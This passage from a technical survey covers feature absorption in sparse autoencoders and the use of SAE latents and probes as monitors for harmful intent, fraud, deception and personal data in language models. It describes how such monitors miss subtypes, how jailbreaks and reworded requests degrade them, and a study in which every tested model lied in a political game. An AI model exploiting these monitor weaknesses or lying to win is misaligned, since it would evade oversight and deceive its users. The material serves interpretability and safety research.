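The two-concept example shows why this works. Suppose the inner dictionary has only the "animal" latent, and the full dictionary adds "bird". With an amount of absorption $\delta$, the inner reconstruction of a bird is $(1 - \delta) f_1$, and its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. The 1 comes from the "bird" direction, which the inner dictionary can't supply at all. The $\delta^2$ comes from the part of "animal" that the child's latent has taken over. If both levels also have an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the loss for a bird changes with $\delta$ by approximately

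$$\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.02$, the "animal" latent would fire on birds at 98% of its normal strength, whereas the same penalty in a standard autoencoder favours full absorption.

The protection works only if a group boundary separates the parent latent from the child. If both are in the same group, such as numbers 30,721 to 65,536, every reconstruction includes either both or neither, and absorption lowers the loss as before. Five sizes give only four boundaries. Bussmann and colleagues found that ten groups reduced absorption slightly more than five but gave worse results when the language model ran on the reconstructions, while three groups had more absorption than five.

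The designer chooses the number and sizes of the levels, and training decides which concepts go where. The loss has no term for generality, so the inner latents go to the concepts that reduce the error most, which are those that occur often and strongly. A parent concept is at least as frequent as its child, so it will usually get an inner latent first. But a rare general concept could be crowded out by common, specific concepts unrelated to it.

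### A toy tree, "Lily" and Gemma 2

Bussmann and colleagues first used artificial data with a tree of concepts in 20 dimensions, in which a concept could occur only if its parent did. They trained a standard and a Matryoshka autoencoder, each with one latent per concept. In the standard autoencoder, the parents' latents turned off when their children's turned on. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, the parents' latents stayed on no matter which child was present, and the decoder columns matched the true directions with only small traces of other concepts. For this test, they drew ten prefix lengths at random for every batch, so no two latents were always in the same group.

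They then looked for absorption in a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, "Lily" and "Sue" each had their own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on them. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents with the same average L0 also had separate latents for the two names, but its latent for female names still fired on both. The example is helpful because the general concept is one of meaning, not spelling, but it is a single hand-picked case.

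The larger test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and the first-letter task. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Training time | About 50% longer | Baseline |

Both dictionaries had 65,536 latents and were trained on the same data in the same order, so the nested loss is the likely reason for the difference. The small drop in reconstruction quality is expected, since absorption frees active latents for other uses. At higher L0, the language model performed about equally well with either dictionary's reconstructions.

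Matryoshka latents also shared less information with one another. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the decoder columns, and it explained 42% of the columns' variance for Matryoshka, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. On a chess-playing model, however, where the board state gives a list of true concepts, the Matryoshka design did no better than the others and slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues give less weight to this result because the chess model is so small that a high L0 uses up much of its capacity.

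### Hedging in the inner dictionaries

Each inner level is a narrow dictionary, so it hedges. In the example above, the best single latent for the inner level would be an "animal" latent tilted about 13 degrees towards "bird". Chanin and colleagues therefore argue in *Feature Hedging* that the Matryoshka design reduces absorption but increases hedging. The innermost level for Gemma had 2,048 latents, in the range where they measured the most hedging. The absorption rate of 0.05 doesn't rule out hedging, because it counts cases where the letter's latent is off, and a latent that mixes in its child features is still on.

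Their remedy relies on the two errors having opposite signs. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder row, and absorption subtracts it. They multiply the loss at each level by a weight $\beta_m$, so that the two can cancel:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \big(\lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \mathcal{S}_m\big) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

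Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{S}_m$ is their sparsity penalty. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary Matryoshka loss, and setting all but the outermost to 0 gives the loss of a standard autoencoder.

They tested this on the toy data with one parent and three children, using an inner level with a single latent. When only the inner loss shaped that latent, its encoder contained positive amounts of all three children. With no inner loss, the amounts were negative. With the inner loss weighted at 0.25, the amounts were close to zero, and the autoencoder recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

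For Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels from 128 to 32,768 latents and set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's weight. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, beat both the ordinary Matryoshka design and the standard one on feature splitting, classification from a few latents, and a test of whether removing a concept's latents leaves other concepts intact. Absorption stayed low. Higher weights did better on a similar test, which removes a misleading cue such as gender from a classifier of professions, but Chanin and colleagues could not explain why.

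Bussmann and colleagues had also tried giving the inner levels less weight. Reconstruction improved, but absorption got worse, so they kept the weights equal. The weights control a trade-off in both studies, which differ mainly in the errors measured. Chanin and colleagues also show that one weight per level can't always balance every parent-child pair, because the amount of hedging depends on how often a child accompanies its parent, and a single level contains parents with both common and rare children. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

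Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change which latents every level must include. Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same latents from one run to the next. Their method scores each latent in the innermost reconstruction by how strongly it affects the language model's next-token predictions. It keeps the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, freezes their encoder rows, and retrains everything else from scratch. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. New dictionaries built around this core matched or beat the Matryoshka baselines on several measures, especially absorption, but automatic descriptions of the latents became much less accurate at the lowest L0.

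In the main version, the core latents don't count towards the limit on active latents. A child's latent therefore can't push them out of the top $k$, which is how top-k dictionaries often silence a letter's latent. But the trends were similar when the core latents did count towards the limit, so this exemption can't be the whole explanation. The frozen encoder rows may also help, because they can't acquire a negative component for a new child.

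### Penalties that follow a tree

The idea of putting a hierarchy into the sparsity penalty is older than sparse autoencoders. In Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, the designer arranges the units in a tree before training, and the rule is that a unit can be active only if all its ancestors are. The method replaces the L1 penalty with

$$\Omega(a) = \sum_{g} \omega_g \lVert a_g \rVert$$

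Each unit has a group $g$, made up of that unit and all its descendants. The vector $a_g$ holds the strengths of the units in the group, $\omega_g$ is a weight, and the norm is either the Euclidean length or the largest entry. Each group's norm tends to push the whole group to zero at once, so the penalty removes complete branches.

For "animal" with the single child "bird", the groups are {animal, bird} and {bird}. With the largest entry as the norm and weights of 1, strengths $a$ for "animal" and $b$ for "bird" cost

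$$\max(a, b) + b$$

Once "bird" is active at strength $b$, "animal" can be active at any strength up to $b$ without adding to the penalty. This removes the incentive behind absorption. With birds in 5% of inputs, other animals in 20%, and decoder columns of length 1, the expected penalties are:

| Dictionary | L1 penalty | Tree penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate "animal" and "bird" | 0.300 | 0.300 |
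| Full absorption | 0.271 | 0.341 |

The tree penalty is lower for the separate units. However, the designer supplies only the shape of the tree, and training determines which concept goes at which position. If birds made up more than about 63% of animals, the dictionary with the lowest penalty among those that reconstruct perfectly would instead have an upper unit that detects birds and a lower unit that detects all other animals. When one member of a category is common enough, a tree doesn't guarantee that the top unit represents the general concept.

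Jenatton and colleagues found that dictionaries adapt well to a given tree. On small patches of natural images with 90% of the pixels missing, a tree-structured dictionary had an error about 9% lower than an unstructured one of the same kind. Its coarse patterns were near the root and its fine ones near the leaves. On 1,714 papers from the machine learning conference NIPS, a tree of 13 topics had common function words at the root and subfields such as neuroscience and optimization further down. When they used topics to sort newsgroup postings, the tree was easier to interpret than ordinary sparse coding but no more accurate.

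The method would need some care in a sparse autoencoder. Jenatton and colleagues warn that requiring non-negative strengths, as sparse autoencoders do, can set a parent to zero while its child stays active, which breaks the rule. They also have no automatic way to choose the tree's shape.

Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, use a simpler penalty. They divide the latents of a sparse autoencoder into five groups and halve the sparsity penalty from each group to the next. They report less absorption, with reconstruction as good as that of the best existing designs. Training probably puts parent concepts in the groups with lower penalties, because parent latents fire often and a lower penalty on them reduces the loss most.

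The two-concept calculation suggests that this should weaken absorption without removing it. If the parent's penalty is a fraction $r$ of the child's, the penalty for a bird is lowest at

$$\delta = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

as long as this is no more than 1. For neighbouring groups, $r$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.58, so the "animal" latent would fire on birds at 42% of its normal strength. For the first and last groups, $r$ is 1/16, and it would fire at 94%. Li and Ren also cite negative correlations between groups as confirmation of a hierarchy. If these are correlations between activations, they point the other way, since a parent's latent should be on whenever its child's is. Absorption itself would make the correlation negative.

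### Latents that need an active parent

A designer can also build the hierarchy into the network instead of the loss. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start from earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a direction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Their design has an ordinary top-k autoencoder at the top level. Each of its latents has a small autoencoder of its own, which works in a space of few dimensions and runs only when that latent is active:

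$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Big( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\mathrm{up}}\, \mathrm{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\mathrm{down}} x\big) \Big)$$

The first term is the general concept. The second projects the input into the small space, selects one child there, and projects the result back. The loss also includes the top level's reconstruction error, at a tenth of the weight, so that the top-level latents are meaningful by themselves and don't just select which small autoencoder runs.

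This design reconstructed activations better than an ordinary top-k autoencoder on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. In one example, a top-level latent for marriage had child latents for divorce and engagement. Muchane and colleagues report that the latents were at least as interpretable as the baseline's.

The design ensures that a child's latent never fires without its parent's, but only for the parent-child pairs it contains. The top-level latents still compete in an ordinary top-k step. If "starts with S" and "short" both became top-level latents, "short" could absorb part of "starts with S", as it does in a flat dictionary.

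*Tree SAE* raises the separate problem that two latents can fire together without being parent and child. Researchers commonly identify a hierarchy by coverage, the share of the child's activations on which the parent is also active. In one trained dictionary, a latent that fired on about 20% of tokens, with no discernible meaning, had perfect coverage of many narrower latents. Another latent represented times, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children were more specific time expressions, but a third fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time latent was only weakly active. Both examples come from Tree SAEs, whose design can force high coverage on a pair regardless of what the latents represent, but the paper also reports a similar mismatch in a Matryoshka dictionary.

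The paper therefore adds a second condition. It trains a linear probe to predict when the child's latent fires and takes the probe's direction, $d_c^*$, as the child's true direction. The score for a pair is

$$S = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder columns of the child and the parent. The score is high only if both columns help to reconstruct the child concept. It was high for the two time expressions and low for the political words. This condition isn't enough by itself either. A latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" was closer to the direction for "Monday" than the time latent was, although its meaning was unrelated. The paper requires both conditions.

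The architecture has two or four layers of latents. Each latent has at most one parent, which is in an earlier layer, and a gate sets any latent with a parent to zero unless that parent is active. The loss adds up the errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. The designer fixes the size of each layer, and training adjusts the links. At intervals, the method reassigns latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens to parents with a large accumulated error and few children. Halfway through training, it removes the parents of latents that are still silent so that they can fire freely. The links thus depend partly on the data, but the method chooses new ones based on unexplained error rather than meaning.

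On GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents, Tree SAEs had roughly as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka autoencoders, and much less than top-k ones. They reconstructed activations better than either. They also had substantially more valid pairs on the paper's own test of hierarchy, which checks whether the parent's and child's columns are both among the five closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAEs are designed to have the property this test measures, so absorption is a more independent comparison, and on it they only matched the simpler Matryoshka design. The paper also reports that many latents never fire and that some of the learned pairs are still unrelated.

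The same comparison included an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time so that they compete to explain the input. According to Plascencia, its designers, Costa and colleagues, had found that it captures hierarchies in synthetic data that flat autoencoders miss. On GPT-2, it had the best reconstruction but more absorption than the top-k autoencoder. This fits the earlier analysis of explaining away, in which better inference more reliably switches off an absorbed parent's latent.

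### Concepts that do not form a tree

A tree allows each concept only one parent, so it can't place "short" under both "starts with S" and "has five letters". Bussmann and colleagues diagrammed how latents in small dictionaries split into narrower latents in larger dictionaries. Some of the narrower latents had several parents, but the researchers kept only the closest one so that the diagram would be a tree.

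The tree penalty requires any two groups to be either nested or disjoint, so it can't place "short" under both S words and five-letter words. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) allows groups to overlap in any way, and applies this to units on a two-dimensional grid, where each group is a small neighbourhood. With one group for all S words and another for all five-letter words, the same penalty could in principle tie "short" to both. For a tree, the central optimization step takes roughly as long as with an L1 penalty, but overlapping groups need more complicated methods. The designer would also have to specify all the groups in advance.

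In the design by Muchane and colleagues, a child with two parents needs a separate copy under each. The design also allows only one child at a time under each active parent, which suits breeds of dog but not a bowl containing both apples and pears. Tree SAEs allow several children at once but give each child only one parent. Plascencia mentions a method by Luo and colleagues that learns the latents and their links jointly. This method derives more of the hierarchy from the data but still produces a set of trees.

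A gate can do harm when two concepts overlap and neither contains the other. In the top-k dictionary that Zhang and colleagues examined, the latent that absorbed the most S words responds to the letters "st", and 44% of its tokens don't start with S. If a Tree SAE made it a child of a correct "starts with S" latent, the gate would switch it off on all of those tokens but leave the S latent unaffected. Alternatively, training could make the S latent fire weakly on words that don't start with S, which would keep the gate open, much as the time latent fires weakly on political words.

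The Matryoshka loss avoids this problem because it has no links. If the S latent is in an inner level and the "st" latent in an outer one, turning the S latent off on "stone" increases the inner error, whether or not "st" is a true child. The "st" latent can still fire on "RestController". But the dictionary doesn't record which latents belong together, so researchers have to infer this afterwards, usually from which latents fire together. This can produce the kind of mismatch that *Tree SAE* found.

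## Detecting harmful intent and other broad safety categories

People who monitor language models usually want to catch a broad category, such as fraud, deception or harmful intent. If a dictionary had a reliable latent for that category, they could read it at every token. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes latents for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but presents them only as plausibly useful for safety. Absorption could make such a latent miss whole subtypes of its category.

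### A fraud latent that misses phishing

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for fraud, but latents for phishing emails and fake invoices have absorbed most of the cases of those two kinds. A developer tests the fraud latent on 1,000 fraudulent requests:

| Kind of fraud | Requests | Alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Fake invoices | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| All other kinds | 800 | 760 | 95% |
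| Total | 1,000 | 770 | 77% |

If the developer looks only at the total, the latent seems to miss about one fraudulent request in four. If those misses were random, someone who made ten phishing requests would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of never triggering an alarm. At the true recall for phishing, the chance is about 60%. The total also depends on the mix of requests in the test. If phishing and fake invoices made up 70% of real fraud, overall recall would be 32%.

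The AUROC, a common summary measure, also hides the problem. It is the probability that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the fraud latent is either on or off, and fires on 1% of harmless requests, its AUROC is 0.88 overall but only 0.52 for phishing. More test data would not reveal this gap unless the developer calculated the results separately for each kind of fraud.

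This example is hypothetical, and no published study appears to have measured absorption for a safety category. The direct evidence comes mostly from tests on the first letters of words. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes another SAE design, still uses the first-letter test from *SAEBench*. A researcher could apply the label-based count from Zhang and colleagues to requests labelled both "fraud" and "phishing", and check how often a phishing latent fires while the fraud latent is off. Current evidence on safety categories is indirect and comes from comparing SAE latents with other detectors.

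### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such a comparison in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), training probes to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAE latents to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity than a linear probe on the full activations to use patterns that merely happen to separate the training examples.

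For training, they took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, two public datasets. They added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply, to some of the harmful requests. A request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked and the model no longer refused. They also made some harmful texts harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar test used other datasets, including requests that look toxic but aren't, and different modifications:

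| | Training | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | "AIM" prompt, role play, "cocky genius" persona, adversarial suffix | "Evil confidant" persona, "Pliny" prompt |
| Changes that make a text harmless | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

When they had jailbreaks of different strengths, they trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. The probes read layer 20, using either the values at the marker that ends the user's turn or each latent's maximum over all tokens. The two approaches worked about equally well.

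| Input to the probe | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| Reconstruction by a Gemma Scope SAE | Lower by 0.002 | Lower by 0.048 |
| Reconstruction by an SAE fine-tuned on chats | Lower by 0.002 | Lower by 0.039 |
| About 5 to 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than full activations |
| Best single latent | Too weak to fit the training data | Usually well below full activations |

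The sparse probes did well on familiar data but lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, while the linear probe hardly changed. The researchers had expected the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half the gap.

Two features of the data may have helped the linear probe. First, Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to clean the dataset. Only the harmless requests had included questions, and one of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to detect question marks. Without this cleaning, the linear probe might have learned the same accidental pattern. Second, only harmful requests received jailbreaks, so a probe could partly succeed by recognising jailbreaks in general. The held-out jailbreaks make this harder but don't rule it out.

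Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research lower priority because of several negative results, not just this experiment. They still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour, and were also encouraged that Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption.

### Absorption and other explanations

Smith and colleagues mention absorption as a known fault of SAEs, but they didn't test whether it caused the gap. The possible explanations predict different results:

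| Explanation | Best single latent | Linear probe on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Other latents absorbed some of the cases | Precise, but silent on certain subtypes | No loss |
| The SAE reconstructs the relevant direction badly | Probably weak | Loss |
| The SAE never learned a latent for harmful intent | Weak | No loss if other latents supply the direction |
| The model has no single concept of harmful intent | Weak | No loss |
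| The latent has a misleading label | Good, but under another label | No loss |

Absorption leaves the reconstruction intact, so it alone can't explain the loss of 0.048. That loss means the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from about 0.1% to about 5%. A misleading label can't explain why the single latent performed weakly, because the researchers chose that latent by performance.

The other three explanations remain possible. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They acknowledge that if the category were vague and subjective, the linear probe's success on unfamiliar data would be surprising. Measuring recall for each subtype would help distinguish these explanations. If absorption were responsible, the best latent's misses would cluster in subtypes that have their own latents, and those latents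 would supply the direction that the best latent left out.

Jailbreaks could also cause misses without any child concept taking over. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, presented the same requests with irrelevant context, a new format or small edits. In all 27 SAEs they examined, added context and formatting changed the latents more than small edits did. They then trained linear safety classifiers on latents from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B and kept the classifiers fixed. To predict which requests the classifiers would repeatedly misjudge, they added up to 20 consistently changing latents per request to the original score. This raised the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.935 for Gemma and from 0.901 to 0.958 for Llama.

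Such changes might include absorption, but the experiment doesn't distinguish it from other changes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) treats absorption as a special case of a latent failing to fire when it should. For example, a "math" latent might stay off when an "algebra" latent fires.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, questioned whether the harmful-intent experiment was a fair test of SAEs, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise better. Marks saw the experiment as testing a broader question about interpretability, whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few human-understandable concepts. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

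Another reader in the Marks thread suggested that the model might have a slightly different concept of harmful intent from the one in the labels, and jokingly called it "schmarmful" intent. An SAE that found this concept could help predict the model's behaviour but still score badly against human labels. That would be a good defence of SAEs as tools for understanding models, but not as monitors, because a monitor has to catch what its operators consider harmful.

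### Probing with scarce or unreliable data

One experiment on one safety category could be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses 113 classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines and whether one statement follows from another. Most of its experiments use Gemma 2 9B, and it repeats the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

Researchers tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard kinds of probe. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its AUROC on test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes included. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples.

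With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Average performance also didn't improve with as few as two training examples or when only 5% of examples were positive. SAE probes didn't do better than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, when up to half of the labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language, logistic regression usually generalised better.

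Absorption doesn't fit all of these results. In the first-letter tests, it increased with dictionary width and fell with L0. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made little difference, while higher L0 helped. Higher L0 also improves reconstruction, which could also explain why it helped. On two of the altered tasks, a probe using one relevant latent beat a probe using eight by 0.024 and 0.052 AUROC. The larger probe did worse because it used irrelevant latents, not because it left out absorbed children. A third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, seemed to need all eight.

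The same researchers' post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* shows how much the choice of baseline matters. When SAE probes could combine information from all tokens, they beat probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. Against a baseline that could also combine tokens, that share fell to 8.7%. Newer SAE designs brought no significant improvement.

A reader of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* objected that even an ideal SAE could lose these comparisons. The experiments used the same layer for every task, but the model might represent some concepts cleanly only at another layer. A probe on the full activations can compensate by combining many weakly related directions, which a sparse probe can't do. Someone who replied agreed in principle but doubted that it made a big difference.

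### Deception

Latents with "deception" in their labels have performed poorly at detecting lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models a role in a political game where lying about their side was the easiest way to win. Every model lied at least once. When the researchers examined lies with Gemma Scope, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were usually inactive. Only one latent, labelled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably.

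Absorption could produce this pattern if a latent for political games or hidden identities activated in place of one for deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't test for this, and suspect that the labels are inaccurate or that the computation is spread across many latents. More simply, these latents may detect text about deception, so they needn't activate when the model itself lies. Without a probe for lying, there is no evidence that the activations contained a deception direction for another latent to absorb.

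Changing the strength of deception latents in Llama 3.3 70B didn't stop it from lying either. This could be because the relevant latents were already off, but mislabeled latents would explain it equally well. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

A more controlled comparison suggests that deception detectors can fail even when the SAE loses little information. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B. One set used the full activations, and the other used an SAE with 131,072 latents. The 1,000 training examples covered fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The tests used four other kinds of lie:

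| Type of lie in the test | Full activations | SAE latents | Best-case probe, full activations | Best-case probe, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

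The first two columns of numbers show the AUROC of logistic regression, which was at or below chance on three of the four tests. To estimate how well a probe could do, Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive. They then trained a new probe on half of the resulting activations from each test set and scored it on the other half. These best-case probes did much better on most tests, and they did nearly as well with SAE latents as with full activations.

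The main problem in this experiment was therefore that a probe trained on some lies didn't transfer to others. The low scores aren't good evidence of absorption, because the full activations gave almost the same results. They aren't evidence against it either, because a probe with access to every latent can use the children as well as the parent.

### Topics and personal data

Broad categories can work well when a classifier uses many latents. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built TopicScope, a monitor that assigns one of seven topics, such as legal, financial or healthcare, to every token as a model generates text. They trained it on 7,000 synthetic conversations and tested it on another 1,500, using latents from ten layers of Gemma 3 1B and 4B. Most versions kept 150 latents per layer.

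On Gemma 3 4B, one of the classifiers had an average F1 score of 87.4% when it used the latents that were most active overall, and 96.4% when it used latents chosen for how well they separated the labelled topics. On Gemma's own responses, the same change raised the share of tokens assigned to a requested topic from 69% to 95%. A broad topic can therefore be recoverable from a dictionary even if finding the right latents requires labels.

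The same classifier scored 96.3% with the full activations, so the SAE wasn't necessary for this accuracy. Another type of classifier did better with the full activations than with the selected latents. The SAE did allow smaller classifiers. Those using fixed sets of latents had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, while those using Gemma 3 4B's full activations had 7.6 to 20.7 million. Mallagundla and Patel also point out that people can inspect each input latent. The topics are business subjects rather than kinds of harm, and the experiment didn't measure absorption.

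SAE latents did bring an accuracy advantage in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes a system the interpretability company Goodfire built for the Japanese technology company Rakuten. The system detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. To protect users' privacy, the developers trained it only on synthetic messages, but it had to work on real ones. They gave recall high priority because a missed address could expose someone's personal data.

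Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. On real English and Japanese messages, classifiers using its latents had higher recall than classifiers using the full activations. In tests on data like the training data, this advantage didn't extend to English-only messages. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE classifier when a detection had to cover exactly the right text, and beat it when partial overlap was enough.

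This contrasts with the harmful-intent study, in which SAE probes transferred worse to unfamiliar data. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including a larger difference between training and real data, and labels for individual tokens instead of whole requests. Its SAE was also narrower relative to the model's activations than most SAEs in earlier studies, which might reduce feature splitting. It might also reduce absorption, but Goodfire didn't test this explanation separately. Personal data may also be an easier category for an SAE, since a phone number is easier to recognise than an intention.

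### Repairing the fraud monitor

A linear probe on the full activations is the most direct fix for the fraud latent. If the model represents phishing as a kind of fraud, the activations contain the fraud direction even when the fraud latent is off. Otherwise, the probe's labelled examples would have to include phishing.

Classifiers that read full activations have done well on some harm benchmarks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three of them, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Its classifiers have 12.6 million parameters, compared with a few thousand for a linear probe, so these scores don't show how well a linear probe would do.

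Rewording is a serious weakness for monitors that read a model's activations. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 models on harmful and harmless requests rewritten with persuasive language, jailbreaks and other changes. Linear probes on the last token of the request did about as well as classifiers trained on text embeddings, which don't use the monitored model. Latent Guard, a monitor that compares activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests, did worse than a word-frequency classifier in every model.

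Reading the activations just before the reply worked better, catching 44% of harmful requests compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But Mishra and colleagues found that the improvement tracked the model's decision about whether to refuse. Such a monitor may therefore fail on the requests the model is most willing to answer, where an independent check matters most. The near-perfect AUROC in the DeepMind study should not be taken as typical for linear probes.

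Another fix is to train a probe on several latents, so that it can add the phishing and invoice latents to the fraud latent, but a small probe may not include them. Suppose every latent has a strength of 1 when active, and the phishing latent fires on 90% of phishing requests. Phishing makes up 12% of the fraud examples, so this latent's average activation on fraud is about 0.11. A latent for money that fires on 50% of fraudulent requests and 30% of harmless ones has a difference in average activation of 0.20 between the two groups. Ranking latents by this difference, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, would put the money latent ahead of the phishing latent.

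A larger probe can include both, but only if the training data contain enough phishing. A kind of fraud that is absent from the training data doesn't affect which latents are chosen. Absorption could therefore make a probe on a few latents work well on familiar data but badly on unfamiliar data. The harmful-intent experiment had that result, but lost information or accidental patterns could also have caused it.

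Hierarchical classification, the subject of a 2011 survey by Silla and Freitas, offers a rule that needs no new weights: if an example belongs to a class, it also belongs to all of that class's ancestors. Applied to latents, the monitor raises a fraud alarm if

$$z_{\text{fraud}} > t_{\text{fraud}} \quad \text{or} \quad z_{\text{phishing}} > t_{\text{phishing}} \quad \text{or} \quad z_{\text{invoice}} > t_{\text{invoice}}$$

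where $z$ is a latent's activation and $t$ is its threshold. If this rule catches 90% of phishing emails and fake invoices, the number of detected frauds rises from 770 to 940 out of 1,000. The extra latents can also add false alarms. Suppose the 1,000 frauds are among 100,000 requests, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%. Precision then falls from 44% to 32%.

The ancestor rule also needs a list of the child latents, and two would probably not be enough, since Zhang and colleagues found dozens of absorbing latents for a single letter. Like the "st" latent, a phishing latent might fire outside its parent category. If it fired on a company's security training, for example, the rule would count that text as fraud. A trained probe could give that latent a smaller weight.

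Searching for latents that fire together may not produce the list, because it misses fully absorbed pairs and can link unrelated concepts, as in *Tree SAE*. It would be more useful to run a linear probe alongside the fraud latent and examine the requests that only the probe flags. If many of them activate the same latent, that latent is a candidate for the list. This method still depends on good labels for the probe.

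*TaxoSAE* (2026) instead builds a known hierarchy into training. It can place a concept missing from training in a broader category without mistaking it for a known subcategory. This might let a monitor recognise a new kind of scam as fraud before anyone adds it to the list. The evidence comes from two small English taxonomies of factual concepts, with three levels and at most 18 concepts at the lowest level. A list of harms would be larger and have overlapping categories.

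| Repair | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on full activations | Labelled examples of fraud | May fail on reworded requests |
| Probe on many latents | Labelled examples that cover the subtypes | May leave out rare or new subtypes |
| Ancestor rule | A list of child latents | Misses unlisted children and adds false alarms |

### Discovering concepts or detecting known ones

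All of these repairs require someone to know what to look for. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovery, where nobody knows the concept in advance and the search is meant to find it. In their account, the negative results concern tasks in which a person specifies the concept beforehand, as in harmful-intent detection. They also cite a test by Wu and colleagues with 500 concepts, in which logistic regression and asking a language model both detected concepts better than an SAE did.

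Movva and colleagues, whose work Peng and colleagues summarise, used SAE latents to find which properties of headlines predict engagement. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using standard topic models, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful. Specific latents can help in such work. A latent for "rabbit" helped researchers show that a model had planned a rhyme before writing the line, which would have been harder with a latent for all animals.

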